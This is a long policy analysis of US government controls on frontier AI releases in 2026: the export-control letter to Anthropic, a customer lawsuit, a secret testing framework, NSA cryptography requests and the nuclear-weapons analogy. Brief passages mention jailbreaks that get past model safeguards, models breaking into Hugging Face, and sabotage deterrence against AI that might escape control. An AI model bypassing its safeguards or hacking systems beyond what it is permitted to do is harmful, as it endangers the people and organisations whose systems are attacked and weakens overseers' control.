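Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two legal powers in his 12 June letter to Anthropic, and it is doubtful that either covered what he did. His most questionable step was to treat a customer's use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export. No court ruled on this, because the government lifted the controls first. The administration has since relied on requests from the NSA and on a voluntary framework that it won't publish.

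### How an is-informed letter works

American export rules normally work through published lists. A company looks up its product and the destination country to find out whether it needs a licence. The Commerce Department can instead use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence.

The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned specific customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and a public rule often followed. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign national in the world and two models that nobody had previously needed a licence to export.

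Because each letter goes to a single company, the department can also restrict one company without restricting its competitors. Just Security reports that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. The White House's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion but doesn't disprove it, since OpenAI never received a letter.

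According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited one power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and another from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces.

| | Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act | Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What the department can control | Emerging or foundational technologies | Any item subject to the Regulations |
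| Reason it must have | The technology is essential to national security | Unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence |
| Countries | Not limited to named countries | Named countries, including China and Russia |
| Requires an export or transfer | Yes | Yes |

Section 4817 could support a worldwide rule, but only if a model is a "technology". Section 744.22(b) also covers software, and a model is more plausibly software than "technology", but this section applies only to certain countries. Neither section helps the government if using a model remotely does not count as an export.

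### Whether a model is "technology"

In the Act, "technology" includes information, such as a jet engine blueprint, that is necessary to develop, produce or use another product. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify any product for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 applied export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Weights fit the Regulations' definition of technology fairly well, since they are information and nobody can run the model without them. But Anthropic's customers don't receive the weights. Mayer Brown says Lutnick's letter would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and appears alongside items such as blueprints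 and diagrams.

The government could make a narrower argument. Export rules already cover some software for breaking into computers and information needed to develop it. Mythos 5 can write exploits, so the department could say it was controlling this kind of information rather than AI models in general. Mayer Brown considers a similar reading of the letter.

The word "necessary" makes even this argument difficult. A Chinese model could reproduce the only exploit in Amazon's report, so Fable 5 is hardly necessary to obtain that information. The government could point to harder exploits that only a Mythos-class model can write, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger.

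Section 4817 also requires agencies to identify the technologies through a process that includes public comment. In 2018, the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI as a broad category. It could not have done so for these two models, because Anthropic had released them only three days before the letter. No court has decided whether the broad category is enough.

### Whether remote access is an export

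Fable 5 stays on the server when someone uses it, but Lutnick treated this use as releasing the model to the user, which would count as an export if the user was foreign.

The Commerce Department had taken the opposite position for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department's export bureau said remote use of software was not an export, provided the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. The department can change its position, but a private letter to one company is an odd way to reverse advice that a whole industry follows.

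Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects a judgement that the department needs additional authority. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes propose a bill just to settle a doubt about existing law, and courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed.

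The government's best reply relies on the exception in the opinions. When a model writes an exploit, source code does reach the user, so the department could plausibly require a licence for that answer. Its case would be much weaker when a customer in Paris asks for help with a cover letter. Lutnick's order did not distinguish between the two cases. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block more hacking requests from foreign users, which is close to what the company's new classifier later did for all users.

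If the department's broad reading is right, it applies to many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI tools over the internet could face similar treatment, particularly if its tools find software flaws.

### Whether a risk from some countries can justify a worldwide rule

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities were public evidence of the risk Lutnick described, but it objects to the reach of the order. The firm knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

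Section 744.22(b) also lets the department require a licence for "specific exports". If that phrase covers every use of a model by every foreigner, the word "specific" seems to exclude nothing.

The department could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer would not open an account under his own name. Blocking only users who appeared to be in China would also have missed anyone who bought access through an intermediary. This is a good practical argument for a broad rule in an emergency, but a weaker reason to keep one, because the government can instead require Anthropic to check who its customers are. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which listed approved organisations, was already a step in that direction.

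The department also had a more transparent way to control the models. The export rules include a temporary category for new items that no other category covers yet. Mayer Brown suggests using it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know the threshold.

### A Canadian employee in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian works in Toronto for a Californian legal software company. At 6 p.m. on 12 June, after Lutnick's letter arrived but before Anthropic switched off the models, she asks Fable 5 to check some of the company's code. Her request goes to a server in the United States, which sends back suggested corrections.

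Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it could answer her. It might have needed one even if she had never opened Fable 5 herself. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* about internal tools that automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model.

Under the older advisory opinions, she had only used software remotely, and Fable 5's weights stayed on the server, so there was probably no export. If the answer had included a working exploit, the department would have had a better case, because source code would have reached her in Canada.

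The department would still have needed to connect her to military intelligence. She doesn't work for a government, and American export rules usually treat Canada more leniently than any other country. The department would have had to argue that Anthropic could not distinguish her from a Chinese or Russian officer using a Canadian account. That argument is a reason to check her identity, and it would no longer apply to her once Anthropic had done so.

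Moving to the company's office in California would not have helped her, because giving her access there would have counted as a deemed export. If her employer had been on the 26 June list, she could have used Mythos 5 from that day, but she would have had to wait until 1 July for Fable 5.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup in much the same position, did sue. The company, which makes AI tools for lawyers, had employees in Canada and used Fable 5. It filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026), and asked the judge to cancel the order. It also indicated that it would seek an injunction to block the order's enforcement in the meantime.

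Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechSpot reports that the company also said each day without the model made it less likely to survive. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so a judge might have asked how Legion came to depend on it so quickly.

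Legion's main legal argument was that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other law. This was probably the best argument available, because the Act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies in court. Legion could not simply have argued that the order was unreasonable, but it could argue that Congress had never given the department power over remote access to a model.

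Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The judge therefore never decided whether the order was lawful. If Lutnick brings back the licence requirement, another customer could make the same argument.

A future case could also involve free speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 but withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before a rehearing took place. If courts treated a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing system would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge. Lutnick's letter provided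 for none of these, as far as public accounts show.

### The voluntary framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework due under Executive Order 14409 was finished, but it did not publish the framework, the tests or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

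The next day, officials met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to review what attendees described as the current draft, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was unclear whether the text was final, despite the previous day's announcement.

The public therefore knows what the framework requires only from the order. It lets a company give the government access to a model for up to 30 days and then release it to trusted partners first. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property during that time. They expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but say those companies may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted partner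 status. Because the tests are classified, a developer may also need staff with security clearances to work with the testers.

The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, because if it published them, a developer could train a model to do well on them without making it safer. But that reason doesn't apply to hiding how long a review takes, who decides or whether a company can appeal. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

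Secrecy also favors companies that have seen the text. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers have particular reason to want to know the rules, because they can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. OpenAI, by comparison, can limit a model to trusted partners for a month.

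The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages and reached an agreement with the government. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed the framework "very partly". In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

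Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for access to their models.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. This is plausible after what happened in June, particularly since the Commerce Department can enforce a letter like Anthropic's for weeks before a court decides whether it is legal.

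### Releases after June

Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Like OpenAI with GPT-5.6, Google was cooperating with the government before the framework existed.

The release of GPT-6 Astra looked more like the process in the order. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI may have done this at the government's request, or because its own tests had rated the model "Critical". It is not publicly known whether Astra or any other model has gone through the finished framework.

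VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the White House official who said in July that companies needed no permission was describing the law, not the government's practice.

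VandeHei does not name the models or his sources for this claim, and "rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release or only that they told a company its safeguards needed more work. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to criticise it, since he called its approach "smart, proactive thinking".

### The NSA and cryptography research

The NSA's most far-reaching requests concern cryptography, where they cover research as well as releases. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

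The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story reprinted in The Jerusalem Post, added Google to the list. Reuters' two sources said that all three companies had paused and that Google's work had almost stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

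On 5 December, the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure, during tests of unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they have always existed. They don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

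The companies supported the government's call to move to the newer standards faster. They rescheduled the change in their own systems, which had been several years away, for the first half of 2027. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

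They did not mention a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests some disagreement with the NSA's request, though a company can comply with a request it thinks unwise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content the next day. He told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided to determine who sees such work and when, according to The Jerusalem Post.

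The NSA was also considering stricter rules. Reuters' sources said these could require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA the first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial customers can do with models in this area. The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be compulsory, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

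The NSA doesn't need a new law to ask a company to stop its research. In the early 1980s, it asked academic cryptographers to let it see their papers before publication, and some agreed. The June letter is a poor model for a compulsory system, which would need legal authority. Export law can restrict findings shared abroad or with a foreign colleague, but it gives the government much less control over research that an American company shares only with its American staff.

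## Whether the nuclear comparison justifies control over release

Ratcliffe did not argue in his prepared text that the government should decide who may use a frontier model. Anyone who takes his comparison as a defence of the June restrictions has to supply the argument for him. It would go roughly like this:

1. Frontier models have abilities like those of a weapon.
2. America's rivals must not get those abilities.
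3. Controlling the release of a model keeps its abilities from rivals.
4. The gain in security is greater than the loss to ordinary users and to people who defend computer systems.
5. So the government should control release.

The nuclear comparison supports the first premise directly and makes the second look obvious. It gives much less support to the third and fourth, which depend on how people copy, sell and use AI models.

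### Whether the models are like weapons

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the first premise. They call AI a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". They write that a model might make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so might having more physics PhDs, which nobody regulates as weapons.

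The PhD example is weaker than it looks because a physicist takes years to train, can refuse to help and can work on only a few projects at a time. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, and a user who gets past the safeguards no longer faces refusals. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote in June 2025, mainly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where it is still uncertain how much a model would help an unskilled person. They say little about hacking, where the evidence is now much stronger.

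The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, objects on different grounds. He was responding to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A nuclear bomb does one thing, he writes, while AI is more like industrialisation. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and free countries restricted those weapons without giving the government control of every factory. He would ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, in the same way.

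But cyberattacks are already crimes in most countries, and the law has little effect on a hacker who works for a foreign government. Industrial countries also did more than ban harmful acts. In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to make or sell explosives, and its customers need permits. Dwarkesh's analogy therefore allows governments to control a dangerous product before anyone misuses it, but it gives much less support to treating a whole model as the dangerous product when most of its users are writing emails or fixing ordinary code.

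In an interview about AI, the journalist Derek Thompson suggested a compromise in which the nuclear comparison applies only to the parts of the technology that are like nuclear weapons. His guest wanted developers to work with the government to remove those abilities. Anthropic attempted something similar with Fable 5, using classifiers that were supposed to let the public have Mythos 5's general skill without its skill at hacking. If the first premise is true of only some of a model's abilities, it supports rules about safeguards, and it supports withholding the whole model only if officials can't trust those safeguards to work.

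*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, likens AI to nuclear winter, the long and unpredictable disruption that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. Its examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media. It warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Control over release would do little about such harm, because no single model causes it. Hacking fits this comparison less well, since one exploit can do great damage overnight.

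### Which rivals, and for how long

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most developed defence of the comparison. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They write mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they expect it to be both essential to a country's power and capable of mass destruction.

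Even they don't expect the United States to keep such AI from every rival. They want to deny the most dangerous abilities to terrorists and small pariah states, and propose deterrence for great powers such as China. Nuclear weapons followed the same pattern. The United States failed to stop the Soviet Union and China from building them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later tried to keep other countries from doing so. Ratcliffe spoke of "adversaries" in general, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter was about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The treaty recognises both countries as nuclear powers, so the precedent for denying them a technology is poor.

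A supporter of the restrictions could make the more modest argument that they delay competitors. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls do this, and say the important question is how to use the time. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. That would be valuable time if security teams used it to repair software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the main technical result was a classifier that blocks one technique.

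Horowitz and Kahn describe another difference that affects how much a delay is worth. They say the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because even a crude one transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They count this against the comparison, and it does mean that a rival with last year's model already has much of what it needs. But it also makes delay more worthwhile for AI than for a bomb. Once a country has tested a nuclear weapon, the effort to keep it from getting one has failed, whereas a country that is seven months behind in AI is still worse off than one that has caught up.

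In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list "advantages that don't plateau" among the features that only AI has. A country with 5,000 warheads gains little from another, but it may gain a lot from each better AI model. If so, the case for delay would apply again to every release, and the government would need a permanent system rather than an emergency order.

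### Whether withholding a model keeps it from rivals

The best evidence for the third premise is the American agencies' accusation that Moonshot trained a model on Fable 5's answers. Collecting answers would have been much harder for Moonshot if the model had been available only to about a hundred known American institutions.

But withholding a model does not prevent harm that starts inside the developer. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased OpenAI research prototype. Withholding a model also does not protect its weights from theft, or keep an ability from a rival that already has it, as with the exploit in Amazon's report.

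Models with downloadable weights are a further problem. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards with a little more training, and that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, the Trump administration supports publishing weights largely because it wants the world to adopt American AI instead of Chinese AI. Encouraging downloadable models while restricting the strongest hosted ones is consistent only as long as the downloadable models are much less dangerous.

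The government was also still letting companies sell powerful AI chips to China "in exchange for a cut of the take", as former export control official Christopher Padilla wrote in the post CyberScoop reported. He called this bad for the industry's competitiveness and for national security.

The two policies don't strictly contradict each other. A finished model can help a hacker today, while a developer needs months to train a new model on the chips. Supporters of the chip sales also argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, and that the United States can hold back its best chips. But if the goal is to keep rivals behind, the chips matter more than any particular model, because a chip works for years and can help train many models, while a model may be the best in the world for only a few months.

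Hendrycks and colleagues would agree with Padilla about the chips. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", licensing each sale and checking where the chips end up. Someone who takes the nuclear comparison seriously should therefore worry more about the chip sales than about the release of Fable 5.

### The cost to users and defenders

Withholding a model is justified only if the harm this prevents is greater than the harm defenders could have prevented by using the model, plus the loss to everyone else. To weigh harm against defensive benefit, Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause catastrophic damage.

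They think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. Power and water companies can leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they can't stop the system to install an update, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. A program such as Chrome, which Google updates often, is much more resilient. The same model could therefore make browsers safer and water systems less safe.

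This weakens the argument of the more than 80 security executives and experts who asked the government in June to lift the controls so that defenders could work faster. They were right about software whose owners repair it quickly. For a water company with 15-year-old equipment, the main problem is installing the repairs, and a model that finds more flaws may just give attackers more to use. Keeping the model from defenders doesn't repair the equipment either. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to replace the old software or disconnect it from the internet.

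Fable 5 was also less useful to defenders when it came back. Security professionals had already complained that its safeguards blocked much of their routine work, according to CyberScoop, and the new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one. A company can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The government's list of 26 June followed the same approach, but it contained only American institutions. It therefore left out the volunteers in other countries who maintain open-source code in much of the software that American banks and hospitals use.

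The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for a staged release than for a complete shutdown. The June shutdown mainly protected against a jailbreak worse than Amazon's, and the government never estimated how likely such a jailbreak was.

### Whether the government should decide

Companies can also control release, and Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public on its own initiative. Those who argue for government control therefore need a reason why the government should decide instead of the company. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, used the nuclear comparison to give such a reason during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company.

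Gruber (2026) quotes Thompson's conclusion that Anthropic could either leave final decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, or face the government destroying the company or removing its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Noahpinion explains in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that Thompson's reason was partly democratic, because Americans elect their government but did not elect Amodei.

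Thompson, however, was writing about a different kind of control, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on what the military could do with its models. In June, the Commerce Department wanted more limits on everyone else's use of them. People can use the nuclear comparison to defend the government's position in both disputes, so it is little help in deciding which limits are sensible.

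Dwarkesh answers Thompson that several companies can build frontier models, so if one refuses the government's terms, the government can buy from another. He accepts that a private company with an insurmountable lead should not have sole control of such technology. His answer works well for a Pentagon contract but poorly for control over release, because more developers means more releases that could go wrong.

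He also worries that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a leader could use them against any model he disliked, for instance one that told users his tariffs were a mistake. This concern applies directly to June, when Lutnick's letter relied on national security and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the danger. Even if officials acted in good faith, they were able to stop a product without explaining themselves, and a less scrupulous government would have the same power.

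The obvious remedy is a law that defines the danger, sets deadlines and lets companies appeal. Gruber complained that Congress was absent from the dispute with the Pentagon, and it was no more visible in June. Padilla's charge of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" is also mostly about process, so a person could agree with him and still think the government was right to worry about Fable 5. He called the Biden administration's proposed AI rules "flawed and overly complex" but more predictable than what followed, and described Trump's White House as "all over the place on AI policy".

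Rejecting the nuclear comparison doesn't rule out control over release, and some critics who think nuclear policy is a bad model for AI have made proposals that leave room for it. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on existing institutions, and one of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments require companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release, with standards similar to those for research on lethal pathogens.

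### AI and nuclear weapons compared

Much of the scholarly debate concerns how far governments' methods for controlling nuclear weapons would work for AI. The table compares the main properties.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Copying | Each weapon needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
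| Civilian use | Mostly separate from weapons work | Often the same model and the same skills |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Attribution | Usually possible for a missile attack | Hard, unless the company has records |
| Deterrence | Threat of nuclear retaliation | Threat of sabotage, so far untested |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure the material | Inspectors can count chips but not copies of weights |

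**Scarce material.** Horowitz and Kahn say AI has no equivalent of uranium. They acknowledge that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. They add that smugglers already get around export controls and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that computing power is still the best predictor of what a model can do, and that the computing used to make models has a correlation of more than 95% with their scores on standard tests.

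Both sides have a point, because they describe different stages. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but running the finished weights takes far fewer. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival that wants to build its own model, but they do much less to stop one that has stolen or downloaded a model.

A reader who claimed to have worked on non-proliferation agreements in the 1970s and 1980s challenged Horowitz and Kahn, writing that governments lost control of uranium and plutonium long ago, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. But nine is still a fairly small number after eighty years. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nuclear controls worked, though imperfectly, and a defender of AI controls could not reasonably hope for more.

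A company that leaks a model's weights still has them, as does everyone who receives a copy, whereas a government that gives away a bomb has one fewer. Klyman and Piliero add that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is relatively easy to notice, unlike transferring a file.

They also argue that a country can run nuclear power stations without the two processes unique to making bombs, enriching uranium to weapons grade and separating plutonium from used fuel. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries based on this distinction. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, since France separates plutonium for civilian fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. But AI has no comparable distinction. A model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help someone design a nerve agent, and an engineer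 who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to repair or exploit them.

Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Private investors have paid for most of what the government would restrict. That makes control more costly and gives companies more reason to resist it, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the models are.

After the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb until they saw more evidence, according to the Modern War Institute. The institute expects no equivalent of those filters for advanced AI, so a rival could pass an important threshold unnoticed.

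Hendrycks and colleagues also think attackers who use AI may be harder to identify, which would make them more willing to attack and could lead a victim to blame the wrong country. A hosted model is an exception because the company can record what each account asks for. Anthropic used such records in 2025 to accuse a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for hacking. Investigators would have no such records if the attackers ran a model on their own computers. This is a reason to keep dangerous models hosted, but not necessarily a reason to withhold them.

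**Deterrence.** During the Cold War, each superpower expected that a nuclear attack would bring its own destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others or that might escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training or damage chips, then openly attack data centres or their power supply with malware, and finally use missiles.

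The serious defenders of the comparison disagree with Ratcliffe most about American dominance. He wanted the CIA to help the United States become "the dominant superpower in the world". Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the proposal for an American Manhattan Project because they think an open attempt to dominate through AI would provoke attacks. They also reject a "hands-off" strategy with no required tests and no controls on chips.

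MAIM has a weakness that nuclear deterrence only partly shares. To know when to attack, a country must know how close its rival is to superintelligence. The Modern War Institute thinks this may be impossible, because even the developer might recognise superintelligence only gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spying and inspections. Secret reviews of unreleased models could add to the problem, because rivals would see less of what American companies have built and might assume the worst.

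**Verification.** Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and install cameras that reveal tampering. Hendrycks and colleagues think similar methods would work for chips. Satellites can spot large data centres, and a chip could time signals to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which would be enough to tell which country it was in. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether the rival was keeping its promises. But nobody has a good way to check how many copies of a model's weights exist.

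Klyman and Piliero would focus on limiting what countries do with AI, since limiting who has it is difficult. They cite a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal intellectual property through hacking. American officials accused China of breaking that promise within about three years, so such agreements need some way to catch cheating. On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for a global agreement on AI, CBS News reported. American control over releases can't replace such an agreement, because it covers only models that the US government has some power over.

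### Moving fast without a risk-free approach

Ratcliffe's call for the CIA to move fast, without waiting for a risk-free approach, would be strange advice for handling nuclear weapons. Even the Manhattan Project, urgent as it was, set a limit on the worst risk. Some of its scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that.

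If Ratcliffe meant that frontier models could do damage on a nuclear scale, he should have named a risk that the CIA would refuse to take, but he named none in his prepared text.

The call for speed fits the comparison much better if he was talking about national advantage. In the 1940s, the US government rushed to build the atomic bomb and tried to keep it from everyone else.

Ratcliffe was also talking about CIA officers, not the general public. The agency investigates officers before hiring them and can monitor how they use a model, and the government can prosecute them if they misuse it. Anthropic can do very little of that with an anonymous customer. It is reasonable to accept more risk with known users, as the government did with the approved users of Mythos 5.

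Ratcliffe said that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist", and Anthropic said a completely jailbreak-proof model is probably impossible. If both are right, the government can't withdraw a model merely because it can be jailbroken, since that test would rule out every model. It has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be, and how likely to cause harm, to justify withdrawal. Compton had a numerical risk limit for the atomic bomb, but neither Ratcliffe's prepared text nor the published accounts of Lutnick's letters contain one for AI.

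## The CIA's plans for working with technology companies

The US government does not build its own frontier models, so the CIA has to get them from companies that also sell AI to the public. Ratcliffe therefore spent most of his speech explaining how the agency was becoming a better customer. Many of the changes had begun months earlier, and he gave few details that would let outsiders judge how well they were working.

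| Change | Before | After | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition framework | Up to 24 months to buy, then at least nine for a security review | Central vetting of suppliers, quicker security approval and a six-month goal | 9 February 2026 |
| Procurement executive | The post existed by 2021 | A new holder from outside the CIA | November 2025 |
| Office of Corporate Partnerships | Several teams dealt with companies | A single point of access | By June 2026 |
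| Directorate of Mission Systems | Directorate of Digital Innovation, founded in 2015 | Narrower duties: cyber security, data and infrastructure | By June 2026, possibly in 2025 |
| Center for Cyber Intelligence | Part of the digital directorate from 2015 | A mission centre that reports to the director | October 2025 |
| Data sprint | Data that lacked common standards | Shared standards and training for officers | Under way in June 2026 |

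### How the CIA buys technology

Before the CIA can use a new piece of software, it has to agree a contract with the supplier, and its security staff have to approve the software for the agency's systems. Ratcliffe's acquisition framework is meant to speed up both steps. The CIA announced the framework on 9 February, promising central vetting of suppliers, a simpler approval process and clearer ways to use the agency's special legal powers to buy prototypes (CIA, 2026). The framework also favours products that companies already sell, according to FedScoop's *The CIA wants to turbocharge commercial tech buying*.

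Efstathia Fragogiannis, who came from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, is in charge. Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026) reports that she joined in November 2025. A CIA official told Nextgov/FCW, a news site that covers government technology, that slow purchasing could keep out innovative new companies.

Ratcliffe spoke of "our new Acquisition Framework and Procurement Executive", but the CIA already had one of each in 2021. INSA's *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition* (2021) describes a talk by Margaret Augustine, then the senior procurement executive. Her office had set up a strategic framework for acquisitions, and she also wanted to buy things faster. The three-year waits Ratcliffe complained about therefore persisted under an earlier framework with a similar aim, which is a reason to wait for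 results before judging the new one.

The CIA had also begun trying faster ways to contract before Ratcliffe arrived. In autumn 2024 it first used "other transaction" agreements, which free an agency from many of the usual purchasing rules. It had awarded five by April 2025, according to GovCon Wire's *CIA's DDI Pursuing Better Relationship With GovCons* (2025). Juliane Gallina, who then ran the digital directorate, said the agreements had taken months to award and that she wanted to issue them much faster.

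### The six-month goal

Ratcliffe said that before he took office, the CIA took up to 24 months to buy technology for agency-wide use and at least another nine to complete the security assessment. That adds up to 33 months, close to the "three years or more" he said the whole process often took. Doing all of this in six months would cut the wait by more than 80%. The reduction would be smaller using Amazon's figures, which put the old purchasing time at 12 to 24 months.

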